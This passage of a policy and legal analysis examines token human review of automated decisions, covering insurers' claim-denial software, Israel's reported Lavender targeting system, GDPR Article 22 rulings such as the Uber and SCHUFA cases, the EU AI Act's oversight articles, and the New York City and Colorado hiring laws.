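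In February 2025 Judge John Tunheim ruled that federal Medicare law barred several of the claims, but he let the plaintiffs pursue the claims based on the terms of their insurance, according to Midpage's *Estate of Gene B. Lokken, The v. UnitedHealth Group, Inc* (2025). UnitedHealth then asked to limit the first exchange of evidence to whether nH Predict had replaced doctors in the named plaintiffs' cases. The court refused that September, according to Becker's *Judge denies UnitedHealth's bid to limit discovery in AI coverage denial case*.

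In March 2026 the court ordered the company to hand over a much wider set of records. Becker's *Judge orders UnitedHealth to hand over documents in AI coverage denial case* reports that these cover how the company evaluated and paid its medical directors, and include the names of staff involved in denials for 300 patients. Pay and performance records could show whether doctors were penalized for disagreeing with the software, which would matter even if they all had plenty of time to review cases. The case was still at this stage in July 2026, when the executors of William Hull, a plaintiff who had died, asked to continue his claim.

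### Laws on what the doctor must read

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1120* (2024) bars software from denying, delaying or modifying care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed doctor or other competent professional may do so, and only "by reviewing and considering" the treating provider's recommendation, the patient's clinical history where applicable, and the patient's individual circumstances. A doctor who signs a batch of denials without opening any of the files does not meet this requirement.

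The law also weakens two of Cigna's other arguments. It covers reviews after treatment as well as before. It also applies to any "artificial intelligence, algorithm, or other software tool", which matters because Cigna (2025), in its formal answer to the lawsuit, denied that PxDx was an "algorithm" but admitted using it to decide whether certain services were medically necessary. Regulators can inspect the software and fine a health plan for each failure, and a plan that wilfully breaks the law commits a crime.

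But the law does not set a minimum time for a review or require a record of which documents the doctor opened. The California Department of Insurance's *Use of Artificial Intelligence, Algorithms and Other Software Tools in Utilization Management* (2025) adds neither requirement. It mostly restates the law and explains the rules against discrimination. A doctor could open each file for a few seconds and claim to have considered it, and a regulator would need the insurer's computer logs to show otherwise.

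A second weakness is the trigger term, "medical necessity". Software may still reject a claim for other reasons, such as a missing billing code or a treatment the plan excludes. Cigna says its records show that this happened to two of the patients who sued: it refused one woman's ultrasounds because her plan did not cover them, and another's fertility treatment because of a code. Such rejections may need no medical judgment, and nothing suggests that Cigna mislabelled them. Still, an insurer that wants to avoid paying for a doctor's review now has a reason to describe a denial as administrative.

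Other states have since passed their own versions. In 2025, Texas barred automated systems from making these denials, even in part. Arizona's law, in force since July 2026, requires a medical director to review each denial individually, use independent medical judgment and not rely solely on anyone else's recommendation. That comes closer to describing the mental work of a review, although a doctor who glances at the file could still say they did not rely "solely" on the software.

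Medicare, the federal insurance programme for older and disabled people, began a pilot called WISeR in six states in January 2026. Technology companies use AI to help screen requests for certain treatments, including skin substitutes and some knee surgery. Only a licensed clinician may decide that a request does not qualify, but the requirement does not set how much the clinician must read before refusing it. The companies have a financial reason to want quick refusals because they receive a share of the money Medicare saves on care it does not pay for, adjusted for the quality of their work.

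### Lavender

Israeli intelligence officers described a similar review in the war in Gaza. In April 2024, +972 Magazine and its Hebrew-language partner, Local Call, published an investigation by Yuval Abraham into Lavender, an AI program that marked suspected members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad as potential bombing targets. According to Fortune's (2024) summary, Lavender gave almost everyone in Gaza a score from one to 100, and its list at one point included as many as 37,000 people.

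Early in the war, the army gave officers sweeping approval to adopt Lavender's lists. They did not have to find out why the program had chosen someone or look at the raw intelligence. One source quoted by Longreads (2024) said officers often served only as a "rubber stamp" and spent about "20 seconds" making sure each target was male before authorising a bombing. Another source, quoted by Common Dreams, described a check of "just a few seconds", although officers had checked more at first.

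The officers knew that Lavender made mistakes. According to +972, intelligence staff checked a random sample of several hundred names by hand and found that the program was right about 90% of the time, and the army approved its wide use because of that result. If the same rate held for all 37,000 people, about 3,700 of them were not militants. Checking that the target was male would catch an error only if the program had marked a woman. Fortune notes that the program's data included some civil defence workers. A male rescue worker marked by mistake would pass the check, however long it took.

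The Israeli military disputed this account. Its position, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2024), is that the computer's output is only advisory and that people make the key decisions. In a statement to The Guardian, the military said that it did not use AI to identify terrorists, that its system was a database for cross-checking intelligence, and that analysts had to examine each target independently to confirm that it was lawful. Nover points out in *Israel's lethal AI* that the military did not deny that Lavender existed.

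This evidence is weaker than the evidence about Cigna because it comes from six intelligence officers whom +972 did not name, and Fortune could not verify what they said. But their account is detailed, and it does not necessarily contradict the military's. The army's rules could have required an independent examination while officers under pressure treated a 20-second check as enough. The dispute would then be about what an "independent examination" means. If the sources are right that the army approved adopting the lists without examining the underlying intelligence, that approval is hard to reconcile with any ordinary meaning of the phrase.

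In both settings, the systems' designers wanted people to spend less time on each case. Muney worried about the cost of hiring more doctors. The +972 article, which Progressive Hub republished, quotes a book by an Israeli intelligence commander about the "human bottleneck" in finding and approving targets.

### Whether seconds are a fair measure

The reported numbers imply very little reviewing time in total.

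| Reviewers | Cases | Seconds per case | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cigna's doctors, two months | 300,000 | 1.2 | 100 hours |
| One Cigna doctor, two months | 121,000 | 1.2 | About 40 hours |
| Israeli officers, if they checked the whole list | 37,000 | 20 | About 206 hours |

The doctor in the second row, who signed van Terheyden's letter, denied roughly 3,000 claims a day, based on about 40 working days in two months. At the average of 1.2 seconds per claim, that would take an hour a day. Even if she had done nothing else for eight hours every working day, she would have had less than ten seconds for each claim, so the case against Cigna's process does not depend on the 1.2-second average being exact. Cigna would have needed about 32 full-time doctors to give each of her claims five minutes.

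Ten officers working eight-hour days could have checked all 37,000 of Lavender's names in under three days. This is only an illustration, because the reports do not establish that officers checked every name.

The best defence of fast reviews is that many cases are easy. A person doesn't need to spend five minutes confirming that a bill arrived twice. If a plan never pays for a certain test for a certain condition, a thousand identical claims may need only one decision, which someone made when they wrote the list of what the plan doesn't cover. A doctor who studied the medical evidence carefully at that point might make fewer mistakes than one who read a thousand files while tired.

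That defence works for claims that depend only on the rule, but the outside doctor needed Van Terheyden's medical record to see that his test was justified. A reviewer who sees only that two codes do not match cannot tell his claim from one that Cigna was right to refuse. The defence is also an argument for changing California's law. Legislators could allow insurers to deny certain claims by rule, as Congress did with tax penalties that a computer calculates, and patients would then know that no doctor had looked at their case.

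The time spent on a case is more useful for identifying inadequate reviews than for confirming adequate ones. Nobody can open a patient's file, read it and weigh it in 1.2 seconds, so a decision made in that time did not involve a review of the file. A longer time is much weaker evidence, because a doctor can leave a file open without reading it, and an officer could spend an hour confirming only that a target is male. If a law required two minutes per case, an insurer could comply by making its software wait two minutes before accepting a decision.

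A more useful measure is how often reviewers overrule the software, compared with how often it is wrong. If a program errs in one case in ten, careful reviewers with the right information should reject roughly one recommendation in ten, and mostly the wrong ones. If they reject almost none, they are missing the errors, however long each review takes. An estimate of Lavender's error rate is public, but the number of targets officers rejected is not. For PxDx, neither figure is public. The spreadsheet ProPublica saw recorded how many claims each doctor denied, not how many of the software's proposed denials the doctor refused to sign.

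## European law on automated decisions and human oversight

European data protection law restricts decisions in which no person takes part, whereas California's law lists what a doctor must consider before an insurer refuses care. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied across the European Union since May 2018. Its Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The GDPR's examples are the automatic refusal of an online credit application and online recruitment without human intervention. The regulation covers companies and most public bodies, and a separate directive sets a similar rule for the police.

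Although Article 22 is worded as a right, it works as a ban that applies even if nobody invokes it. It has three exceptions. An organisation may fully automate a decision if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if a law authorises it and provides safeguards, or if the person has explicitly consented. If the organisation relies on a contract or consent, it must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

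### The incentive to add a person who agrees

Article 22 of the GDPR covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing. If a bank's software rejects a loan application and the bank sends the rejection automatically, the bank needs one of the three exceptions to the article's ban, must give the applicant meaningful information about the logic involved, and must normally offer a review by a person. If an employee takes a real part in the decision, the ban and the right to human review do not apply. The GDPR's general rules on fairness and accuracy still apply, and Metikoš (2023) notes a long academic debate over whether the duty to explain the logic extends beyond Article 22 decisions.

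The easiest way to avoid these duties is to have an employee approve whatever the software recommends. A bank that openly automates its refusals then owes its customers more than a bank with a reviewer who never disagrees. Thomas Helbing's *Automated individual decision-making (Article 22 GDPR)* describes the rule's purpose as protecting people from becoming the "mere object of a machine decision". Routine approval defeats that purpose, because an applicant is in much the same position whether a clerk approves the rejection without reading it or no one sees it at all.

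In February 2018, three months before the GDPR applied, the EU's national data protection regulators finished joint guidelines warning organisations that they could not escape Article 22 by "fabricating human involvement". If an employee routinely applies the software's output without actually influencing the result, the decision is still solely automated. To count, oversight must be more than a "token gesture". The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data. The regulators also told organisations to record how far people are involved, and at what stage, when they assess a system's risks to privacy.

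The guidelines are not binding law, and they leave it difficult to tell whether an employee is really reviewing the software's decisions. An employee who always agrees with the software may be approving its output without checking it, or may be carefully checking a program that is nearly always right. Whoever has to determine which is true must usually rely on records that the organisation itself keeps.

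### The Uber drivers

Four Uber drivers raised this problem in the Dutch courts after the company closed their accounts for alleged fraud. Uber's ERAF software used dozens of rules to look for signs of fraud. According to Uber, its operational risk team then investigated each case under internal protocols that required it to consider facts beyond the software's output. The law firm De Clercq reports that two employees had to agree before Uber closed an account. In 2021 the Amsterdam District Court accepted this description and held that there had been meaningful human intervention.

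The Amsterdam Court of Appeal disagreed in April 2023, for reasons set out in *Uber judgment*, an account of the ruling by the law firm BDK Advokati. Closing an account ended the driver's contract with Uber and the income from it, so the decision had legal and significant effects. Uber had also used data from the software to assess the drivers' reliability and behaviour, which amounted to profiling. The case therefore depended on the role of the two employees.

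Uber had not explained how the employees who did the reviews, at an office in Kraków, influenced the outcome. The court noted, in a passage the AI Incident Database quotes, that Uber had not made clear their "qualifications and level of knowledge". Nothing showed that anyone had contacted three of the drivers or given them a chance to respond. According to Turner (2023), whose account is sympathetic to the drivers, the judges found that the reviews were not "much more than a purely symbolic act". They held that Uber's decisions about the three drivers were based solely on automated processing.

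The fourth driver lost. Uber had interviewed this driver before closing the account, which persuaded the court that a person had really taken part.

The two courts heard much the same description of Uber's process, but the district court treated the protocol as good evidence of what the employees had done, while the appeal court wanted evidence from each driver's case. The appeal court's approach is better, because a protocol only describes what staff are supposed to do. The Israeli army's reported rules on Lavender and the short checks its officers described show how much practice can differ from the rules. The GDPR also requires an organisation to demonstrate that it complies, so it is fair for a company to lose when it cannot explain what its reviewers contributed.

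Still, the court accepted rather weak evidence in the fourth case. An interview shows that someone spoke to the driver, but not that the driver's answers could have changed the result. A company could conclude from the ruling that a short call before every dismissal is enough. The court also found only that Uber had not shown its employees made a difference, not that they never overruled the software.

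Uber also refused to explain its automated decisions, arguing that this would reveal trade secrets and help fraudsters. The judges held that these concerns did not justify a complete refusal and that Uber had wrongly denied the three drivers information. Eurofound, an EU agency that studies working conditions, records a further ruling in October 2023 that Uber had failed to comply.

### The 2026 fine

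In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, fined Uber €824,990,000 after finding a "complete absence of human intervention" in decisions to deactivate drivers' accounts. The case began with a complaint by more than 170 French drivers and covered events from 2018 to 2022. *Automated decisions* (2026), by CNIL, the French regulator that received the complaint, explains that Uber's systems temporarily deactivated accounts over suspected fraud, and temporarily or permanently deactivated those of drivers with low customer ratings.

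Uber disputes part of this, saying in a Reuters report carried by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre that suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief and that it had never automated permanent deactivations. The European Data Protection Board reports in *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making* that Uber has stopped the violations and has appealed, and that no court has given a final decision. The penalty is the second-largest so far under the GDPR, according to Sterling's *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*.

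If the fine survives the appeal, leaving people out of such decisions will be expensive. The fine also makes hiring a token reviewer more attractive, since one employee's salary is tiny compared with €825 million. Whether companies hire real or token reviewers will depend on how closely regulators and courts examine what the reviewers do, as the Amsterdam appeal judges did in 2023.

### A credit score as a decision

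A company can also keep people in the process by splitting it, so that one organisation's software produces a score and an employee of another acts on it. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates how likely someone is to repay a loan and sells the result to lenders. A woman the court called OQ was refused a loan after SCHUFA supplied negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA what data it held on her and how it had calculated her score. SCHUFA told her the score and the general method, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It also said that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

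In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually known as the SCHUFA case, the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that calculating the score could itself be the automated decision. It reasoned as follows:

1. Article 22 applies only if there is a decision, if that decision rests solely on automated processing, and if it has legal or similarly significant effects.
2. The GDPR does not define "decision". Its introductory text says that a decision "may include a measure", so the word is broad enough to include calculating someone's creditworthiness.
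3. Nobody disputed that SCHUFA's scoring was profiling, and the question from the German court described it as automated.
4. The German court had found that when a consumer's score was too low, a bank refused the loan "in almost all cases". The score therefore affected the consumer significantly, whoever sent the refusal.
5. Where a score plays a "determining role" in the granting of credit, producing it is itself a decision under Article 22.

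The judges worried that there would be a gap in the law, and "a risk of circumventing Article 22", if only the bank were treated as making a decision. SCHUFA would then have no duty to explain its scoring under the rules on automated decisions. The bank would have that duty if its own decision was automated, but it generally would not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score.

The Court of Justice applied a different test from the one in the Uber case, where the Amsterdam judges looked for signs that the employees had contributed something. The Court looked at how strongly the outcome depended on the score, so it did not need to ask who worked at the bank, how well they were trained or how long they spent on each file. A regulator can estimate that dependence by comparing scores with decisions. Having a clerk sign each refusal does not take the scoring outside Article 22 if the clerk nearly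 always follows the score.

The test has uncertain limits, however. Verfassungsblog (2023) notes that the court relied on the German court's description of how lenders behaved. The judges set no threshold, so it is unclear whether a score would still be decisive if banks refused 80% of low scorers. High agreement between scores and lenders' decisions can also mean that the score is accurate and careful lenders reach the same answer independently. The judges also tied their argument about circumvention to a case with three parties, so an organisation that both calculates a score and acts on it could argue that the ruling does not cover it. Its customers would still face the same problem if the score settled the result.

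The ruling allows credit scoring of this kind if it falls under one of the three exceptions. The court left it to the German judges to decide whether Germany's law on scoring provided one. Those judges had expressed serious doubts, because the law regulated the use of a score but not its calculation.

### The Dutch criteria for meaningful intervention

The Dutch regulator has tried to describe in more detail what meaningful human review requires. It published a draft, *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), for consultation in March 2025 and final guidance that July. According to the Dutch government website NL Digital Government, the final version gives organisations examples and questions about people, technology, design, process and governance.

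Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention* explains that reviewers must consider all the relevant factors, including ones the algorithm did not use. A bank employee who sees only the score and the data behind it would have trouble doing this. An algorithm may lack, for example, a driver's explanation for a suspicious trip. Reviewers also need the authority to override the software, according to PPC Land's report on the draft. When it announced the consultation, the Dutch regulator warned that time pressure or an unclear system could affect the outcome, Privacy-Web reports.

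These criteria describe working conditions, and an inspector can check many of them, such as which documents appear on a reviewer's screen, how many cases the reviewer must finish in a day, and whether overriding the software needs a manager's permission. But the guidance consists mostly of questions for the organisation to answer about itself. It is a tool for designing a review, and a company with a weak process could describe that process too favourably in its answers.

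Public bodies can struggle with these rules too. The Dutch tax administration, for example, uses automated tools to select tax returns and benefit applications for closer attention. After the government's lawyers gave an opinion on these tools in March 2024, the finance ministry asked the regulator for its view and received *Advies artikel 22 AVG en geautomatiseerde selectie-instrumenten* (2024) that October. The regulator has raised three serious concerns with the tax administration. It questioned whether the administration could show that its selection criteria were objective and lawful, and it found no regular checks for discrimination. It also found that meaningful human intervention did not always follow a selection, or that the administration could not yet demonstrate it. The administration planned to finish checking the tools that potentially pose the greatest risks to citizens and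 small businesses by the end of 2026, and to correct any faults afterwards.

### The UK's 2025 Act

The United Kingdom kept the GDPR as domestic law when it left the EU, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D, according to Eduverse's *Automated individual decision-making*. Under Article 22A, a decision counts as solely automated when there is "no meaningful human involvement" in it, so the regulators' warning against token gestures is now part of the statute. Anyone applying this test must consider, among other things, how far the decision was reached through profiling.

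The Act also relaxed the rule that the test triggers, so an organisation in the UK may now take most significant decisions automatically without one of the three old exceptions. It must tell people about the decision and let them comment, obtain human intervention and contest the result. A stricter rule remains for decisions based on sensitive data, such as health or ethnicity. Since full automation is easier to justify, an organisation has less to gain from pretending that a person took part, though it could still use a nominal reviewer to avoid the safeguards.

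The Act does not define "meaningful", but Article 22D lets the Secretary of State make regulations declaring that certain kinds of cases do, or do not, have meaningful human involvement. A minister could use this power to rule out reviewers who see only the software's recommendation, or to declare that a single click is enough.

This is better than the way US intelligence agencies defined "collection", because the regulations are public and both Houses of Parliament must approve them. But Parliament normally can only accept or reject such regulations, not amend them. The government is also a large user of automated systems, in areas such as benefits and immigration, so a minister who defines the term is partly setting the limits on the government's own departments.

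The Act has similar rules for the police. They may skip the usual safeguards for specified reasons, such as to avoid obstructing an investigation, if they reconsider the decision with meaningful human involvement as soon as reasonably practicable. The only check on the software may then be a police employee, and the person affected may not know there was a decision to contest.

### The EU's proposed change to Article 22

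The European Commission, which drafts EU laws, proposed its own changes to Article 22 in November 2025 as part of its Digital Omnibus package. The article would list the circumstances in which an organisation may make automated decisions, rather than being phrased as a right to avoid them. The three circumstances would be the same as now. The most important change is that an organisation could treat full automation as necessary for a contract even if a person could have made the same decision. Under the stricter 2018 guidelines, automation is not "necessary" if the organisation could reach the same goal by an effective and less intrusive method.

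The Commission's approach has some merit, because lenders that may openly automate small loans have less reason to employ people to approve the software's answers, and applicants will know that they can ask for a human review. But fewer people will get a human decision in the first place. The proposal would also keep "solely" as the word that triggers the rules without defining it, so the argument about token reviewers would continue wherever none of the exceptions applied.

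The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, must both agree before the text changes. This part of the package has moved more slowly than the changes to the AI Act, and the existing Article 22 remains in force.

### What an overseer must be able to do under the AI Act

Unlike Article 22, the EU's 2024 AI Act requires human oversight of every AI system it classes as "high-risk", whether or not a person also takes part in the decision. Annex III of the Act lists most of these systems, including many used in hiring, credit, public benefits, policing and border control. The Act divides the duties between the "provider", which develops the system, and the "deployer", which uses it. A company that sells software for ranking job applicants is a provider, and an employer that uses it is a deployer.

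Article 14 is mainly about design. The provider must build the system so that people can "effectively" oversee it while it is in use, and must supply it so that the overseer can do five things. The table separates the Act's wording from the questions it leaves for others to answer.

| The overseer must be able to | Fixed in the text | Left open |
|---|---|---|
| Understand and monitor the system | Covers its capacities and limitations, and spotting anomalies and malfunctions | How much understanding is enough (provider and standards) |
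| Remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine | Names the bias, especially for systems that make recommendations | Whether a warning is enough or the design must counteract the bias (provider and standards) |
| Interpret the output correctly | Must take account of available tools and methods | Which tools to supply (provider) |
| Decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output | Applies "in any particular situation" | How easy an override must be (provider), and how managers treat staff who use it (deployer) |
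| Intervene or stop the system | A "stop" button or similar procedure that brings the system to a safe halt | What counts as safe for that system (provider and standards) |

All five abilities are required only "as appropriate and proportionate", and the provider is the first to interpret those words. European standards bodies are writing technical standards to make these requirements more precise. A provider that follows an officially recognised standard is presumed to comply with the requirements that standard covers, so the people who write the standards will in practice settle many of the open questions.

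The fourth ability is the most useful against token involvement. A system that lets a clerk approve recommendations but not reject them would plainly not provide it. But Article 14 requires only that overseers be able to do these things, so the system still complies if the clerk has an override button and never presses it. The article also does not generally require a person to approve each decision before it takes effect, so a human on the loop can be enough. Whether people who know about automation bias correct more errors is an empirical question, and compliance with the Act does not depend on the answer.

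### Two people for a biometric match

Article 14 has a stronger rule for remote biometric identification, such as using a camera to compare the faces in a crowd with a database. The deployer may not act on a match unless at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. The rule does not cover systems that only confirm a person's claimed identity, such as a phone that unlocks after scanning its owner's face.

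This is one of the most precise human oversight duties in the Act. It specifies how many people must check a result and requires them to do so separately, before anyone acts on it. Another article requires the system's logs to identify these people, so an inspector can trace who verified each result. The Act does not define what counts as verification. Two employees who each glance at a pair of photographs for a second might satisfy the requirement, and the Act's introductory text allows one of them to be the system's operator.

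The exception covers many of the cases in which a false match would do the most harm. The two-person rule does not apply to systems used for law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum if EU or national law treats the rule as disproportionate. A police force cannot exempt itself, but a member state can pass a law that exempts it, and the Act does not define "disproportionate". A stadium might therefore need two people to confirm a match before turning away a banned fan, while police in the same city needed only one before detaining a suspect.

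### What the deployer must do

Article 26 sets out the duties of the deployer, the organisation that uses the system. The deployer must follow the provider's instructions, assign oversight to people with the necessary "competence, training and authority", and give them the support they need. It must monitor the system and stop using it if it has reason to think the system presents a serious enough risk. It must also keep the automatic logs that it controls for at least six months. If an Annex III system makes or helps to make decisions about people, the deployer must tell them that it is using the system. That last duty avoids the weakness of "solely", because it applies even if an employee has the final say.

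The Act requires deployers to keep logs for at least six months and to assign someone to oversee the system. It lets the deployer judge what is "necessary" and expressly preserves its freedom to organise its own staff. It does not set a minimum time per case or a maximum caseload, or require the deployer to count how often overseers reject the system's output. Cigna's medical directors would probably have met the "competence" and "authority" requirements, since they were doctors with the power to refuse, but they reportedly did not see the patient's file or have time to read it. A regulator might treat both as part of the "necessary support", but the text does not explicitly include them.

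Article 26 has a stricter rule for police who use an AI system to search recorded footage for a suspect or a convicted person. They must ask a judge, or an administrative authority whose binding decisions a court can review, to authorise each use in advance or within 48 hours. They do not need this authorisation when they first identify a potential suspect from objective facts directly linked to the offence. The police may not take a decision with an adverse legal effect on anyone "based solely" on the system's output. The drafters reused this term from the GDPR, where it triggers the rule on automated decisions, six years after regulators warned organisations against fabricating human involvement to avoid that rule.

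### When a provider can conclude that its system is not high-risk

None of these duties applies unless the system is high-risk, and Article 6(3) lets the provider make the first judgment. A system on the Annex III list is exempt if it does not pose a significant risk of harm to people's health, safety or fundamental rights, "including by not materially influencing the outcome of decision making". It qualifies if it is meant only for at least one of the following:

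- a narrow procedural task, such as sorting incoming documents into categories;
- improving the result of work that a person has already finished, such as polishing the language of a report;
- detecting patterns in past decisions or departures from them, without replacing or influencing the earlier human assessment unless a person properly reviews it;
- preparing for an assessment, for example by indexing or translating files.

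The first two are sensible exemptions for ordinary office software. The last could apply much more widely. A provider might describe a program that ranks benefit applications for a caseworker as preparation for the caseworker's assessment. SCHUFA made a similar argument, that it only supplied information, and the Court of Justice warned that treating the score as a "preparatory act" would create a risk of circumvention.

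The legislators blocked much of this route with one fixed rule. A listed system is always high-risk if it profiles people, which means automatically using their personal data to evaluate, for example, their work, finances, health or behaviour. Credit scoring does this, and so do most programs that rank applicants. The rule applies even if a person makes the final decision, so Article 6(3) is considerably stricter than New York City's hiring law, where human involvement in the decision can put a tool outside the law's scope. A provider that wants the exemption therefore has a reason to argue that its program evaluates documents instead of the people who wrote them.

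The Act leaves many other terms undefined, including "materially influencing", "narrow" and "preparatory". It required the Commission to publish guidelines with practical examples by 2 February 2026, but the Commission missed that deadline. Until a regulator or court disagrees, whether the oversight rules apply depends on how the provider interprets these terms.

A provider that claims an exemption must document its reasoning before it puts the system on the market, give the document to national authorities if they ask for it, and register the system in an EU database. In 2025 the Commission proposed abolishing this registration, but the Parliament and the Council kept it. Regulators can reclassify a system and can fine a provider that misclassified it to avoid the rules. The public can look up exemptions for systems such as hiring software, but entries for systems used in policing, migration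 and border control go into a non-public part of the database. Outsiders will therefore find it hardest to check the exemptions that public authorities use in their most coercive work.

### When the rules apply

The AI Act's oversight rules were due to apply to the systems in Annex III from 2 August 2026. Standards and guidelines were running late, and the EU postponed the rules that year. The current dates are:

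| Rules | Original date | Current date |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk systems listed in Annex III, such as hiring, credit and policing | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in products under EU safety laws, such as medical devices and lifts | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

Articles 14 and 26 therefore do not yet bind anyone. The delay gives the standards bodies time to settle some of the open terms before companies have to comply, and gives providers longer to sell systems under the old rules. A system already on the market when the rules start to apply is generally exempt until its design changes significantly, although systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. Until the two articles apply, a person who wants to challenge a token review in the EU must rely mainly on Article 22 of the GDPR and the meaning that courts have given to "solely"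 and "decision".

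## Laws that stop applying when a human takes part

The EU's AI Act can apply even when a person has the final say. Several American rules on automated decisions work more like Article 22 of the GDPR. They contain a human-involvement exemption, so a company or agency owes fewer duties, or none, if a person plays a large enough part in the decision. The rules differ in how much the person has to do and who checks that they did it.

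### New York City's hiring law

New York City passed the first law anywhere that requires bias audits of commercial hiring software. New York City Council's *Local Law 144 of 2021, Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2021) bars an employer from screening applicants with an "automated employment decision tool" unless an independent auditor has tested the tool for bias within the past year. The employer must also publish a summary of the results and give applicants who live in the city ten business days' notice.

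The auditor calculates the rate at which the tool selects people of each sex and race, then divides each rate by the rate for the most-selected group. If the tool advances 50% of white applicants and 35% of Black applicants, the ratio for Black applicants is 0.7. The law sets no minimum ratio, but under a rule of thumb in American discrimination law, a ratio below 0.8 is a reason to investigate.

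The law covers tools that "substantially assist or replace discretionary decision making". In practice, "assist" matters more than "replace". *Null Compliance* (2024), a study of how employers responded to the law, found no sign that any vendor sold a tool that entirely replaced people in hiring.

The city agency that enforces the law gave the phrase a narrower meaning. Under the New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023), a tool substantially assists or replaces a decision only if the employer does one of these things:

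- relies solely on the tool's output, such as a score or ranking;
- gives the output more weight than any other criterion;
- uses the output to overrule a conclusion drawn from other factors, including a person's judgment.

The rule still requires an audit in the department's example, where an employer uses software to screen résumés and schedule interviews but people make the final choice.

But a score can strongly influence a decision without outweighing every other criterion. Suppose an employer gives equal weight to a software score, a recruiter's rating of the résumé and a written test. If most applicants do about equally well on the résumé and the test, the score determines who gets an interview, yet the law does not apply. An employer whose software counts for 40% of the total could escape the law by cutting that to a third and raising the other two criteria to a third each. The council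 wrote "assist" into the law, so it plainly meant to cover tools that leave a person in charge. The department's definition therefore leaves a loophole, even if the department only wanted, as it explained, to give it "greater focus".

The definition also depends on facts only the employer knows. Two companies can use identical software, and the law can cover only one of them because it gives the score more weight. Someone who applies to both can't tell which one must have the software audited.

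### Eighteen audits from 391 employers

The law took effect in July 2023. By mid-September Fleischer-Black, in *NYC AI Audit Law*, could find published results from only five companies.

*Null Compliance* reports a wider search that autumn. Its 155 Cornell University students were trained to act as job seekers and spent up to 30 minutes on each employer, looking through its website and its LinkedIn and Indeed pages. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants among 391 employers. Disclosure was only slightly more common among the 267 employers with openings in the city at the time, which accounted for 14 of the audits and 12 of the notices.

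A missing audit may be lawful, so the researchers warn against reading this as a compliance rate of 5%. The employer may not use such software, or may have decided that its software falls outside the definition. It may also have emailed its notice to applicants, in which case the students could not see it because they did not apply for any jobs. Or it may be breaking the law. The researchers call this "null compliance", meaning that outsiders can count the employers that comply but not the ones that don't.

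The employers' replies suggest that the definition accounts for some of the gap. Of the 26 that answered a follow-up survey, 23 said the law did not apply to them. One company used such tools elsewhere but had stopped using them for jobs in New York. Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) also found employers avoiding the tools altogether, although the city was not enforcing the law. Other employers seem to have misread the definition. Some told applicants that they did not rely "solely" on software, which is not enough to escape the rule. Another published an audit but argued in a long disclaimer that its tool was not covered.

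Employers also have a financial reason to decide that they are exempt. By the researchers' calculation, a violation that continues all year costs at most $547,500. A discrimination lawsuit can cost far more, and a bad audit could help the people suing. Of the 386 ratios in the published audits, only nine were below 0.8. Yet auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many tools on the market, perhaps most, fall below 0.8, and several had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. The published audits therefore probably make the tools look fairer than they are. The researchers also drew their sample of employers mainly from firms that hire Cornell students or offer many internships, and hiring for lower-paid work may look different.

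### The state's audit of the city

The New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, examined the city's enforcement of its AI hiring law from July 2023 to June 2025 and called it "ineffective". DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarises the findings, published in December 2025. The city department responsible for enforcement relied on complaints, but when the auditors called the city's 311 hotline to make some, operators misrouted 75% of the calls. The department had also reviewed 32 published bias audits and found one problem, while the state auditors found at least 17 possible problems in the same set.

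Relying on complaints is a poor way to enforce this law, because an applicant who received no notice doesn't know that software scored her and so doesn't know to complain. Reviewing published audits doesn't help her either, because an employer that considers itself exempt won't publish one.

The department accepted most of the Comptroller's recommendations. The most useful change may be its promise to interview employers and ask for demonstrations of their tools "where appropriate". An inspector who watches a recruiter at work can see how much the score affects decisions, which can't be learned from a website.

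### Colorado's replacement law

Colorado passed a broader law in 2024. According to Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026), it regulated AI that was a "substantial factor" in important decisions about jobs, housing, medical care, loans and other services. It never took effect in that form. Lowenstein Sandler's *Colorado's AI Landscape* records that the state postponed it from February to June 2026, and that the attorney general then said he would not enforce it while a replacement was pending. By then the law faced heavy industry criticism and a federal court challenge.

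Governor Jared Polis signed the replacement for the Colorado AI Act on 14 May 2026. It applies to decisions made from 1 January 2027, although a lawsuit by Elon Musk's company xAI could delay it (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency*, 2026).

Colorado's *Senate Bill 26-189* covers technology that "materially influences" a decision. The output must be more than a trivial factor, and it must affect the outcome, "including by constraining, ranking, scoring, recommending" or classifying. A hiring score that counts for a third of the total would normally meet this test, so employers generally couldn't avoid the law by giving the score the same weight as other factors, as they can in New York City.

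ZwillGen, a law firm, reads the second condition as requiring that the output "actually affects the outcome". That could be hard to prove in individual cases, because a recruiter can always claim that she would have rejected the applicant anyway. The statute partly addresses this problem by also covering an output that meaningfully alters "how a consequential decision is made". The attorney general may add presumptions and examples, and a presumption that a ranking affects the result would counter most such claims.

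Colorado uses human review as a remedy instead of an exemption. A company must tell people that it uses the technology and, within 30 days of a bad outcome, explain the part the technology played. The person can then ask for "meaningful human review", which the statute defines in unusual detail. The reviewer must be trained, have authority to change the decision, consider the available and relevant primary evidence, and understand the main factors behind the output. The reviewer must also "not default to the system output". A company that employs a token reviewer must still give the notice and the explanation, so it gains much less from the pretence than it would under Article 22.

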